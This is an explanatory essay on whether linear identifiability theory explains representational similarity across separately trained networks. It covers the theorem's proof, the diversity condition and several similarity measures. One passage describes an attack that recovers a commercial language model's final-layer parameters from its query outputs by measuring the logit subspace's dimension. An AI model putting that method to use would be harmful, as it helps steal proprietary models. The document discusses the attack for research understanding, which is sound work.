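# Does identifiability theory explain why different neural networks learn similar representations?

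## What is the similarity to be explained, and how is identifiability supposed to explain it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on examples. Training starts from random weights, and two runs that start from different weights also finish with different weights. Yet when researchers give both trained networks the same inputs and record the numbers each computes on the way to its answer, they often find that a simple transformation brings one set of numbers close to the other. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), this similarity increases as models become larger and perform better, and it can extend to individual neurons, though how much similarity researchers find depends heavily on how they measure it.

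Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) illustrate the effect in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. They trained a small word-prediction model twice on the same large body of text and had it summarize each input in two numbers so they could plot the results. The two plots looked different, but a single linear map, fitted afterwards, aligned them.

Roeder and colleagues explained this similarity using identifiability theory, the part of statistics that deals with what data can and cannot determine about a model. Their idea, roughly, is that a network's predictions determine its internal representation almost completely, so networks that have learned to make the same predictions can differ little in their representations. The idea also matters in practice, because people who build a tool for reading or controlling one network's internals want to know whether it will work on another.

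### Layers, logits and loss

A neural network computes in steps called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs a new one. These numbers are called activations, and the vector of activations a layer computes for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. For a language model, the input is the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a representation has hundreds or thousands of entries, for example 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The cleanest case of separate training is two runs with the same design and data but different seeds, where the seed is the random number that determines a run's initial weights and the order of its training data. Researchers also compare networks that differ in size, design or training data, where a resemblance is more surprising.

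The last layer has a special place because only a short formula separates it from the output. Write f(x) for the last-layer vector that the network computes for input x, its embedding, and g(y) for a vector that the network stores for each possible label or next token y, its unembedding. The inner product of the two (multiply matching entries, then add up) is the logit, a raw score for y. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

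p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all candidates y′.

All the complicated computation happens inside f. Any layer before the last is a hidden layer, and its activations affect the output only through further nonlinear computation.

Training lowers a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, averaged over the data. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with one distribution when the data follow another. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next and a model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. Its average loss is about 1.20, the best possible is about 0.69, and the KL divergence is the difference, about 0.51. The unavoidable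 part does not depend on the model, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount, bringing the model's distribution closer to that of the data.

A probe is a linear function of a network's activations that researchers train to detect a concept, such as negation in a sentence. A steering direction is a vector that they add to activations to change what the model does. Both are expressed in one particular network's coordinates.

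### What data can settle about a model

*Sampling difficulties with problematic priors*, a page in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, gives a small example of non-identifiability. Its model describes measurements that scatter around a mean μ, where μ is written as the sum of two parameters, λ₁ + λ₂. The values 1 and 2 fit the measurements exactly as well as 0 and 3, or −100 and 103. More measurements do not help, because the parameters enter the model only through their sum, so μ is identifiable but λ₁ and λ₂ are not. All the pairs with the same sum form an equivalence class, a set of models that no data can distinguish, and it makes sense to report what the members have in common. The page fits three versions of this model, from unidentified to fully identified, and all three give the same estimate of μ, roughly 0.16.

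A second example from the same manual, in Stan's *Collinearity of predictors in regressions*, is closer to neural networks. It models a yes-or-no outcome whose log-odds are the product δ(α − β). Multiplying δ by any nonzero constant and dividing α and β by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged. Similarly, doubling every embedding and halving every unembedding in the last layer of a network changes no logit. Because f(x) and g(y) are vectors, the embeddings can be not only rescaled but multiplied by any invertible matrix, as long as the unembeddings are multiplied by a matching matrix that cancels the change. The softmax adds another freedom, because K probabilities that must sum to one need only K − 1 numbers, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

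A network's weights are not identifiable. As Roeder and colleagues point out, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, gives different weights that compute the same function. They therefore studied the functions f and g instead of the weights. They aimed to establish linear identifiability, the property that models with equal output distributions have last-layer representations equal up to an invertible linear map. It is easy to see that such maps leave the predictions unchanged. Roeder and colleagues proved the converse, that under a certain condition only such maps leave the predictions unchanged.

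### Consistent or correct

The word "identifiability" comes from two traditions, which the machine-learning literature has often conflated. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, trace one to textbook statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always give different distributions. The other comes from econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950) assumed that some true structure had produced the data and asked whether any other structure in the same model could also have produced them.

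Nelson and colleagues call the two senses statistical and structural identifiability. Statistical identifiability means that every optimal training run gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that every optimal training run recovers the hidden factors that generated the data, again up to a simple transformation. One of their examples is a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. With unlimited data, everyone gets the same line, so its slope is statistically identifiable, but the line does not recover the curve that generated the data.

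For photographs, the hidden factors would be things like the kind of object, its colour, its position and the lighting. In *Position*, a paper introducing the theory to practitioners, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) ask the reader to imagine a renderer that turns such factors into an image. Structural identifiability then means being able to run the renderer backwards. Some ambiguity remains even then, since the same colour can be described in more than one coordinate system. Reizinger and colleagues make nearly the same distinction as Nelson and colleagues, but call the two kinds "relative" identifiability (two trained models agree with each other) and "absolute" identifiability (a trained model agrees with the truth).

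Structural identifiability is the stronger property, because if every run matches the truth, the runs must also match one another. But proving it requires assumptions about how the data are generated, and these can be hard to believe. Reizinger and colleagues discuss a result on SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give altered copies of one picture similar representations. The proof assumes that the hidden factors are distributed uniformly on the surface of a sphere and that the alterations disturb them equally in all directions. The assumption about alterations does not describe heavy cropping, which matters a great deal in practice.

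We want to explain a similarity between pairs of trained networks, so the relevant kind of identifiability is statistical, which is the kind Roeder's theorem establishes. A structural result would also explain the similarity, if its assumptions held. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger et al., 2024) gives one for ordinary classifiers. Under its assumptions about how the data arise, training with cross-entropy recovers the hidden factors up to a linear map.

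### Four grades of universality

Universality is the empirical claim that separately trained networks learn the same representations, features or circuits. This covers several claims of different strength, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

In the weakest sense, two networks are similar if they hold the same information, meaning that whatever a decoder can recover from one network's activations, a decoder can also recover from the other's, however complicated it has to be. Any two networks that preserve their whole input are similar in this sense, however each one scrambles it.

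Sameness of geometry requires more, namely that the two networks arrange the inputs alike. It comes in degrees, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, order the criteria in use by strength. The strongest requires two representations to agree on all distances between inputs. A weaker one requires them to agree only on the order of those distances, and one of the weakest only on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues argue that recent studies of the same pretrained models disagree about convergence because they apply criteria of different strengths.

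Equality up to an invertible linear map fits awkwardly into such a scheme because it need not preserve distances or even nearest neighbours. If two representations have the same distances between all inputs, they are related by a rigid motion, which is a linear map apart from a possible shift of origin. But two representations related by an invertible linear map can have different nearest neighbours. For example, if three inputs have representations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of the first is the second. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold moves the second input to (10, 0), so the third becomes the nearest neighbour of the first. A linear probe still gives the same outputs after the stretch if its coefficient on the first coordinate is divided by ten. More generally, any invertible linear map preserves everything that a linear readout can extract.

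A feature is a single unit of a representation, often a direction in activation space, that stands for something recognizable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, mentions early work that found single neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Saying that two networks share features means that individual features in one can be matched to individual features in the other, which is a more specific claim than saying that the two spaces correspond as wholes.

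Circuits are the most demanding case. A circuit is a set of features and the connections among them that together carry out a computation. Barez and colleagues say the research programme that popularised the term in 2020 treated networks as features joined by understandable algorithms. Two networks could represent the same quantity in the same way but compute it differently, just as two people can get the same answer by different arithmetic.

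### The argument

The explanation of similarity by identifiability is a chain of five premises.

1. Good models of the same data approach the same conditional distribution, that is, they give nearly the same probability to each label or token for each input.
2. Models with equal conditional distributions have linearly equivalent representations.
3. Near-equality is enough: models whose distributions almost agree have representations that are almost linearly equivalent.
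4. The result covers the layers and the models in which researchers see similarity.
5. The similarity that they see is of the kind the result predicts.

If all five hold, separately trained networks learn similar representations because they learn to make the same predictions, and those predictions determine the representation up to a linear map.

The argument for premise 1 is that cross-entropy is lowest when the model's distribution equals that of the data, so with unlimited data, perfect optimization and a flexible enough network, every run ends at the same distribution. Nelson and colleagues show that this holds even if the networks cannot match the data exactly, provided that a single best approximation exists for each input and the network is flexible enough to reach it.

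Premise 2 is the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. Its diversity condition requires the differences between unembeddings to span the whole representation space.

Premise 3 is needed to extend the theorem to real training, where no two runs end with exactly equal distributions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* (2025) is devoted to when this extension is justified.

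Premise 4 is about scope. The theorem applies to the last layer of models that end in the softmax formula above. Roeder and colleagues say these include image classifiers, the language models BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several methods that learn by distinguishing matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones. Much of the work on similarity, and much of the work with probes and steering directions, is about hidden layers instead.

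For premise 5, the prediction is only that the representations are equal up to an invertible linear map, so a fair test needs a measure that ignores such maps. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* states the general principle that a similarity measure should not change under transformations that leave the model's distribution unchanged.

Roeder and colleagues made the core of this argument in 2020. They were interested in reproducibility, because a representation that comes out the same every time spares people from retraining. They stated the theorem for the limit of unlimited data and computation, then ran experiments to see how close real networks come to it. Linear similarity rose with more data, larger networks and longer training. In 2025, Reizinger and colleagues extended the argument to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that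 capable networks of many kinds are converging on one shared representation. They suggested that the resemblance extends across training methods because many methods that look different minimize some form of cross-entropy. They acknowledged that the theory assumes infinite data and complete convergence, and that it does not account for initialization or the course of training.

In the 2024 workshop paper *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity through Identifiability*, Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi called the theory "a partial explanation" because of two difficulties. The theorem requires models to assign exactly equal likelihoods to the data, but models trained from different initializations rarely do. Two models can also both come close to the lowest possible loss and still have highly dissimilar representations.

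## What does the linear identifiability theorem prove?

The theorem compares two models with equal output distributions. It does not involve training, and it applies regardless of how the models came to agree or how accurate their predictions are.

### Which models it covers

The theorem applies to any model that ends in the softmax formula, p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f and g can be any functions that output vectors in the same M-dimensional space. In a next-token predictor, g is a table with one vector per token, and in an image classifier, g(y) is the set of final-layer weights for class y. Many classifiers also add a constant, called a bias, to each logit. Roeder and colleagues cover these models by appending a 1 to f(x) and the bias to g(y). The map between two models' original embeddings, without the appended 1, can then include adding a constant vector as well as multiplying by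 a matrix.

Contrastive models, which learn to pick an input's true partner from a set of distractors, have the same form. For example, Contrastive Predictive Coding can take a patch from the top half of an image and try to identify the matching patch from the bottom half. Here f encodes the top patch and g encodes each candidate. The candidates change from one example to the next, so Roeder and colleagues let the sum in the softmax run over a random set. Word2Vec, a method for learning word vectors, is outside the family because it applies a further nonlinearity to the score.

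The two models can have different architectures. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that f and g can have any number of hidden layers. The basic theorem requires only that both models have the same labels and the same M.

### The proof

Write f and g for the first model's functions and f′ and g′ for the second's, and suppose that the two models always give the same probabilities. Pick any two labels a and b. Both models give the same ratio p(a | x) / p(b | x), and in this ratio the softmax denominators cancel:

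exp(f(x)·g(a)) / exp(f(x)·g(b)) = exp(f′(x)·g′(a)) / exp(f′(x)·g′(b)).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

This is one linear equation, which is not enough to determine the M entries of f′(x). But every pair of labels gives another. Choose M pairs, write the first model's differences g(a) − g(b) as the columns of an M × M matrix L, and write the second model's as the columns of L′. The M equations become

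Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x),

where ᵀ marks the transpose, the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. If L and L′ are invertible, then

f′(x) = A f(x), with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ.

The matrix A depends only on the unembeddings, so it is the same for every input. The map between f and f′ is therefore linear, even if both functions are highly nonlinear.

The unembeddings follow from the same equation. Replacing f′(x) by A f(x) gives

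(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = Aᵀ(g′(a) − g′(b))·f(x) for every x.

If the embeddings span the whole space, the vectors multiplying f(x) on the two sides must be equal, so g′(a) − g′(b) = A⁻ᵀ(g(a) − g(b)), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A. The embeddings are multiplied by A and the differences between unembeddings are multiplied by A⁻ᵀ, so their dot products stay the same.

Roeder and colleagues stated this second half for the unembeddings themselves, as g′(y) = B g(y) for some invertible matrix B, which is slightly too strong. Adding the same nonzero vector c to every unembedding adds the same number to all the logits for a given input, so the probabilities do not change. But this turns an unembedding of zero into c, and no matrix can do that. Later versions of the theorem therefore use differences between unembeddings. Nielsen and colleagues also state that, under the diversity condition,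 two models give the same distribution if and only if such a matrix A exists.

A result from *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) makes it easier to see why the theorem holds. A language model's last-layer vector can be recovered, up to an unknown linear map, from the log-ratios of its output probabilities. If the vector has D entries, D suitable log-ratios are enough. Two models with identical outputs also have identical log-ratios, so their last-layer vectors must be the same up to a linear map.

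This also has a practical use. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues published an attack that recovers a commercial language model's final layer from its answers to queries. As Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, a model returns tens of thousands of logits, one per token, but computes them from a much shorter last-layer vector. The lists of logits therefore all lie in a subspace whose dimension is normally the length of that vector. The attacker first measures this dimension, then reconstructs the unembeddings up to a change of coordinates.

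### The diversity condition

The proof needs M linearly independent differences between unembeddings. Every difference is a linear combination of the K − 1 differences from one fixed label, so the number of labels K must be at least M + 1. The second half of the proof also needs the embeddings to span the space. Only one of the two models has to meet both requirements. Its vectors Lᵀ f(x) then span all M dimensions, and the other model's vectors L′ᵀ f′(x), which are equal to them, can do so only if L′ is invertible too.

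Language models have more than enough labels. GPT-2 has roughly 50,000 tokens and, depending on the version, between 768 and 1,600 dimensions. Roeder and colleagues add that randomly chosen unembeddings are almost never linearly dependent, so a network with enough labels meets the condition at the start of training. Nelson and colleagues prefer to treat diversity as a condition on the model, because it requires only that the data have enough labels. For a next-token predictor, diversity effectively means that the final linear layer has full rank.

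However, having enough labels does not guarantee diversity. When Carlini and colleagues applied their attack to the smallest GPT-2, they recovered a dimension of 757 rather than the full 768. Khilar reproduces a similar shortfall in a toy model by confining the last-layer vectors to a smaller subspace. The shortfall in GPT-2 is small, but the random-weights argument would not have predicted it, because that argument describes a network before training.

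Classifiers often have too few classes to meet the diversity condition. Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes and has a 512-dimensional last layer. Its unembedding differences span at most nine dimensions, so the embeddings can vary freely in at least 503 dimensions without changing any of the probabilities. Roeder and colleagues ensured diversity in their own simulated classifier by using 18 classes and only two dimensions.

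*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that a representation can contain information that has no effect on a classifier's predictions. Appending extra information q(x) to any classifier's representation, with zero weight in the output layer, leaves the predictions unchanged. But a probe may now find something it could not find before, such as the background of a bird photograph. Sevetlidis concludes that predictions alone cannot show that a representation is compressed or has discarded irrelevant information. Such a claim needs other support, for instance from the architecture, the training objective or direct measurement.

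### A worked example

The smallest interesting case has two dimensions and three labels, the fewest that allow diversity in two dimensions. Model 1 gives two inputs the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). We get Model 2 by multiplying these embeddings by the matrix A, which has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and the unembeddings by A⁻ᵀ, which has rows (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1).

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
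| Embedding of input 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Embedding of input 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Unembedding of label a | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Unembedding of label b | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Unembedding of label c | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Logits for input 1 (a, b, c) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Logits for input 2 (a, b, c) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Angle between the embeddings | 90° | 45° |
| Lengths of the embeddings | 1 and 1 | 2 and about 1.41 |

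All six logits agree, so the probabilities do too. Each model gives its most likely label a probability of about 58% and the other two about 21% each. The outputs on these inputs therefore can't distinguish the models, even though the angle between the embeddings is half as large in one model as in the other.

The proof recovers A from the unembeddings alone. It starts by subtracting label a's unembedding from those of labels b and c in each model. In Model 1 the differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so L is the identity matrix. In Model 2 they are (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1), which are the rows of L′ᵀ. Because L is the identity, A is the inverse of L′ᵀ, which has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1).

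### What equivalent models share

Models related in this way form an equivalence class, and whatever survives every invertible matrix is common to all of them:

- Linear separability. If a flat boundary separates two groups of inputs in one model's last layer, some flat boundary separates them in every other model's.
- Linear readouts. Any number that a probe w can compute from one model, as w·f(x), the probe A⁻ᵀw computes exactly from the other.
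- Parallel differences. If the step from one embedding to another is parallel to the step between two others, it remains so. The ratio of the lengths of the two steps is also the same.
- Points on a line stay on a line, and a plane remains a plane. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, list these among the properties that survive any invertible linear map, even one combined with a shift.

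Probes and steering directions are both lists of M numbers, but they convert differently between models. A steering direction is a displacement between points in the space, so it is multiplied by A, like the embeddings. A probe is multiplied by A⁻ᵀ, like the unembedding differences. For example, the displacement (1, −1) in Model 1 is the step from input 2 to input 1, and that step is also (1, −1) in Model 2. As a probe in Model 1, (1, −1) gives 1 for input 1 and −1 for input 2. The probe that gives these values in Model 2 is (0.5, −1.5), while (1, −1) would give 2 and 0. Yao and colleagues prove that, without some extra structure such as a way of measuring angles, no consistent rule converts probes into displacements.

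If a readout exists in one of two equivalent models, a matching readout exists in the other, but a particular training procedure may not find both. Researchers often fit a probe with a penalty on its length to prevent overfitting. As Yao and colleagues note, that penalty depends on the coordinates, so the same procedure can produce readouts that do not correspond. The difference between the average embeddings of two groups does correspond across the models, because averages and differences change by A. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, may give directions that do not correspond, because stretching one coordinate can change which direction comes first.

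### What is left free

The theorem does not fix lengths or angles. If two embeddings do not lie on one line through the origin, we can choose A to make the angle between them any value strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, so their cosine similarity can be any value strictly between -1 and 1. Nearest neighbours can change too, as the earlier example of stretching one coordinate showed.

The theorem also leaves individual neurons undetermined. In Model 1 the first coordinate is 1 for input 1 and 0 for input 2, so someone inspecting it might call it a detector for input 1. In Model 2 the first coordinate is 2 for one input and 1 for the other, so that description doesn't fit. The information is still in Model 2, but reading it requires both coordinates.

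Real networks may have less freedom than this, because their architecture rules out some choices of A. Most modern language models rescale the last hidden vector to a fixed length before computing logits, so all these vectors lie on a sphere. Model 2 could not be such a network, since its embeddings have different lengths. Khilar describes how Carlini and colleagues use this fact in their attack. A linear map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, and fitting the ellipsoid narrows the unknown matrix from any invertible one to a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. If the inputs are varied enough to determine the ellipsoid, and any learned rescaling after the normalization is counted as part of the unembedding, two normalized language models with the same predictions would have the same angles between hidden vectors and the same nearest neighbours. Every neuron could still differ between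 the two models, since a rotation mixes the coordinates.

When one network serves as both f and g, as in a metric learning method that Roeder and colleagues include in their model family, A must equal its own inverse transpose. The only matrices with that property are again rotations and reflections.

Another response is to choose the coordinates deliberately. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the "causal inner product" of Park and colleagues, which applies a particular matrix to the unembeddings and its inverse transpose to the embeddings. Ordinary inner products in the new coordinates are supposed to reflect meaning. This picks one member of the equivalence class, but all members make the same predictions, so the reason for preferring one must be something other than its predictions.

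### Models without diversity, or of different widths

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removes the basic theorem's diversity condition and its requirement that both models have the same M. The paper starts from the fact that the probabilities depend only on inner products between embeddings and unembedding differences. Any part of an embedding at right angles to all the unembedding differences therefore does not affect the probabilities, and neither does any part of an unembedding difference at right angles to all the embeddings.

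Marconato and colleagues therefore keep only the parts of the embeddings and unembeddings that affect the output. For the embeddings, this is the subspace 𝓜, obtained by projecting the span of the unembedding differences onto the span of the embeddings. The reverse projection gives the corresponding subspace 𝓝 for the unembeddings. The two subspaces have the same dimension, which they call the model's effective complexity. For the ten-class classifier above, it is at most nine.

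They prove that two models give the same distribution exactly when the models have equal effective complexity and invertible linear maps take one model's projected embeddings and projected unembedding differences to the other's, in a way that preserves the inner products. If the widths are equal and diversity holds, the projections change nothing and the result is the same as before.

This makes it possible to compare a ten-class classifier of width 512 with one of width 2,048. If they make identical predictions, their embeddings match linearly in at most nine dimensions, and the theorem implies nothing about the rest. The result is less helpful for language models of different sizes, because effective complexity cannot exceed width. A 1,600-dimensional model that uses more than 768 of its dimensions can never have exactly the same distribution as a 768-dimensional one. Explaining any similarity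 between their last layers therefore requires an argument about models whose distributions are only nearly equal.

Marconato and colleagues show how linear identifiability can fail outside the subspace, using an example of three tokens with unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three tokens are enough for two dimensions, but these vectors all have the same first entry, so their differences lie along the second axis. The first coordinate of an embedding therefore adds the same amount to every logit, which the softmax cancels. Adding a cosine wave to that coordinate, as Marconato and colleagues do, leaves the next-token distribution unchanged but distorts the embeddings nonlinearly.

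### Properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

Researchers have found many linear patterns inside language models. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues ask whether a pattern found in one model must appear in every model with the same distribution.

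Two unembedding differences are parallel within 𝓝 exactly when the corresponding log-ratios of probabilities are proportional. In the example, log[p("easy") / p("easiest")] would have to be a fixed multiple of log[p("lucky") / p("luckiest")] after every possible text. Two models with the same distribution have the same log-ratios, so differences that are parallel within 𝓝 in one model are also parallel within 𝓝 in the other. This guarantee does not extend outside 𝓝, so vectors that are fully parallel in one model need not be fully parallel in the other.

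They also study patterns that involve asking a question. Let s be a text, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and q a query, such as "What is the written language?". A model represents the query linearly if the embedding of s followed by q is a linear function of the embedding of s alone, plus a constant:

f(s, q) = A_q f(s) + a_q for every text s.

The matrix A_q and the vector a_q depend on the query but not on the text. The embedding of the text alone therefore already contains the answer to the query, and a linear map extracts it. Marconato and colleagues require this to hold only within a chosen subspace, such as one containing the differences between the tokens for possible answers.

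When diversity holds and the subspace is the whole space, it takes one line to show that equivalent models share this property. If f′ = A f, then

f′(s, q) = A(A_q f(s) + a_q) = (A A_q A⁻¹) f′(s) + A a_q,

so the second model also represents the query linearly, with A A_q A⁻¹ in place of A_q. Without diversity, Marconato and colleagues prove the same result on the condition that the pattern lies in the parts of the representation that affect the output.

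Linear probing follows from this. Suppose the query is "Is the text written in English?" and the model represents it linearly on the tokens "yes" and "no". Then a linear probe on the embedding of the text alone, followed by a softmax, reproduces the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give given both the text and the question. If such a probe exists for one model, one exists for every equivalent model. This notion of probing is stricter than the usual one, which requires only that a probe classify most examples correctly.

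The result requires the two models to share a vocabulary, although Marconato and colleagues expect a version restricted to shared tokens to hold. It also does not explain why any model has linear patterns. If one model has the property, all its equivalents do, but the theorem is equally consistent with none of them having it.

Marconato and colleagues point out that language models look more regular than their theorem requires. Researchers often show parallel differences by plotting the first few principal components of the vectors. Equivalent models can differ by distortions of any size outside 𝓜 and 𝓝, and large ones would dominate these plots and hide the pattern. The pattern is visible, so the distortions must be small in the models examined so far. Marconato and colleagues offer two explanations. These models may happen to satisfy diversity, which rules out such distortions, or the architecture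 or training algorithm may favour regular solutions for reasons outside the theory. The first explanation may be enough for GPT-2, which uses nearly all of its dimensions. It cannot apply to a ten-class classifier with 503 spare dimensions, so equal predictions would not explain why two such classifiers had similar embeddings throughout the last layer.

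## How similar are retrained networks, and can the measures be trusted?

According to premise 5, the similarity researchers see is the kind the theorem predicts. For last layers, this means that the representations are equal up to an invertible linear map. Researchers usually test for similarity by running two networks on the same inputs and reducing the two sets of activations to a single score. Several scores are in common use, and the same pair of networks can score near the maximum on one and near zero on another.

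### Four measures

Tables X and Y contain the first and second networks' activations on the same n inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Centring, which subtracts each column's average, removes any constant shift between the networks.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds the next most correlated pair, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same network, and continues until no dimensions remain. The usual score is the average of these canonical correlations. An invertible linear map does not change which weighted sums are available, so it does not change the correlations.

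CCA gives equal weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot and directions in which they hardly vary. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first uses principal component analysis to discard the low-variance directions, then applies CCA to the rest. This loses some of CCA's invariance, because SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map leaves the retained subspace unchanged (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, 2019).

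Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which compares the inner products between inputs. Its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The score is high when pairs of inputs with large inner products in one network also have large inner products in the other. Rotations preserve inner products, and uniform scaling cancels in the fraction.

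The fourth measure, mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN), is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, averaged over inputs.

| Measure | What it ignores | Score for two models in the same equivalence class |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 |
| SVCCA | Invertible linear maps that keep the retained subspace | 1 if the retained subspaces correspond, otherwise possibly lower |
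| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling | Can be close to 0 |
| mKNN | Any change, linear or not, that keeps the neighbour lists | Can be close to 0 |

CCA is therefore the measure that matches the theorem's equivalence class. Equivalent models always get a CCA score of 1, but a score of 1 does not prove that two models are equivalent, because their unembeddings must also correspond.

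Linear CKA can be close to 0 for two models that make identical predictions and whose embeddings differ only by an invertible linear transformation. Suppose a model's embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1. Shrinking the first coordinate tenfold and stretching the second tenfold swaps the variances, and making the opposite changes to the unembeddings keeps every prediction the same. The CCA score between the original and altered models is 1, while the linear CKA score is 200/10,001, or about 0.02.

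### Should a measure ignore every linear map?

Kornblith and colleagues accept that a linear map leaves a network's output unchanged if the next layer's weights are adjusted to compensate, but they argue that a similarity measure should not ignore such maps.

Their case rests partly on a theorem that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to every representation of full rank. The n rows of such a representation, one per input, are linearly independent, so an invertible matrix can turn them into any other n linearly independent rows. Some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images, so even the whole training set would be too small for such a measure to distinguish their full-rank representations.

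Kornblith and colleagues also argue that training is sensitive to scale. In the linear case, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its input varies most, so stretching a representation changes how later layers learn from it, but rotating it does not. They also found that scale is consistent across networks. Networks trained from different initializations had similar largest principal components, and therefore similar distances between inputs, but CCA does not take this similarity into account.

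To compare the measures, they trained ten convolutional networks that differed only in their initialization on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which ought to be the layer at the same depth. They found the right layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA and at most 15.1% of the time with SVCCA. With CCA, they found it 10.6% of the time when they averaged the squared correlations and 1.4% when they averaged the correlations themselves. The gap was much smaller for Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. Every measure passed the test there, and CCA with squared correlations was among the best.

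The identifiability theorists reply in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* that what a measure should ignore depends on how one defines the quality of a representation. Their principle takes the model's output distribution as the standard, but they do not claim that the measure they build on it is right for every purpose.

The theorists' choice is appropriate for premise 5, because a low CKA between two models with identical predictions would not be evidence against the theorem. It is also easier to avoid having too few inputs in the last layer of a language model, since researchers can run the model on as much text as they like. The dispute may hardly matter for language models that normalize the last hidden vector. As explained above, if the inputs are varied enough, two such models with equal predictions can differ in that vector only by a rotation or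 reflection, and CKA ignores those too.

### Roeder's experiments

Roeder and colleagues measured similarity with CCA and SVCCA, so their experiments test roughly the right property. They began with a simulation in which all the theorem's assumptions hold. They drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, divided the plane radially into 18 classes and added 20 dimensions of random noise to the input. They trained one network on these classes and used its predictions as the true labels, which guaranteed that another network of the same design could represent them exactly. They then trained two such networks, each with two-dimensional embeddings, from different random weights. After about 4,000 training steps, a linear map closely aligned the two sets of embeddings.

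The second experiment used contrastive models with 64-dimensional embeddings, trained on CIFAR-10 with the patch-matching task described earlier. The embeddings of the two models in a pair became more similar during training, and they were more similar when the models were trained on more images. Similarity also rose when Roeder and colleagues widened the hidden layers in steps from 64 to 8,192 units, with five pairs of models at each step.

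In the third experiment, Roeder and colleagues ran the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and recorded a vector for each token at the last layer and at three earlier layers. They applied SVCCA to every pair of models, keeping 16, 64, 256 or 768 principal components, and averaged the results over the pairs. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than the earlier ones. They took this as support for the theorem, which covers only the last layer.

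### Is the pattern specific to the theory?

The simulation shows that ordinary training can come close to the predicted limit under ideal conditions. The other two results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations.

Width also affects the hidden layers, which the theorem does not cover. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between separately trained networks rose towards 1 as they widened the layers, and that the early layers approached 1 first. Whatever causes this in hidden layers might also cause it in the last one. Under the theory, wider networks would have more similar representations because their output distributions are closer, and there is some evidence that they are closer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* reports that, in a simulation much like Roeder's, wider networks had both closer distributions and more similar representations.

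The theorem does not strictly cover the GPT-2 comparison, because the four model sizes have different output distributions. An equally simple explanation is that all four models must choose among the same tokens, and this shared task constrains layers more tightly the closer they are to the output. The models also differ in depth, so it is unclear which of their earlier layers correspond, and a poor pairing would lower those layers' scores.

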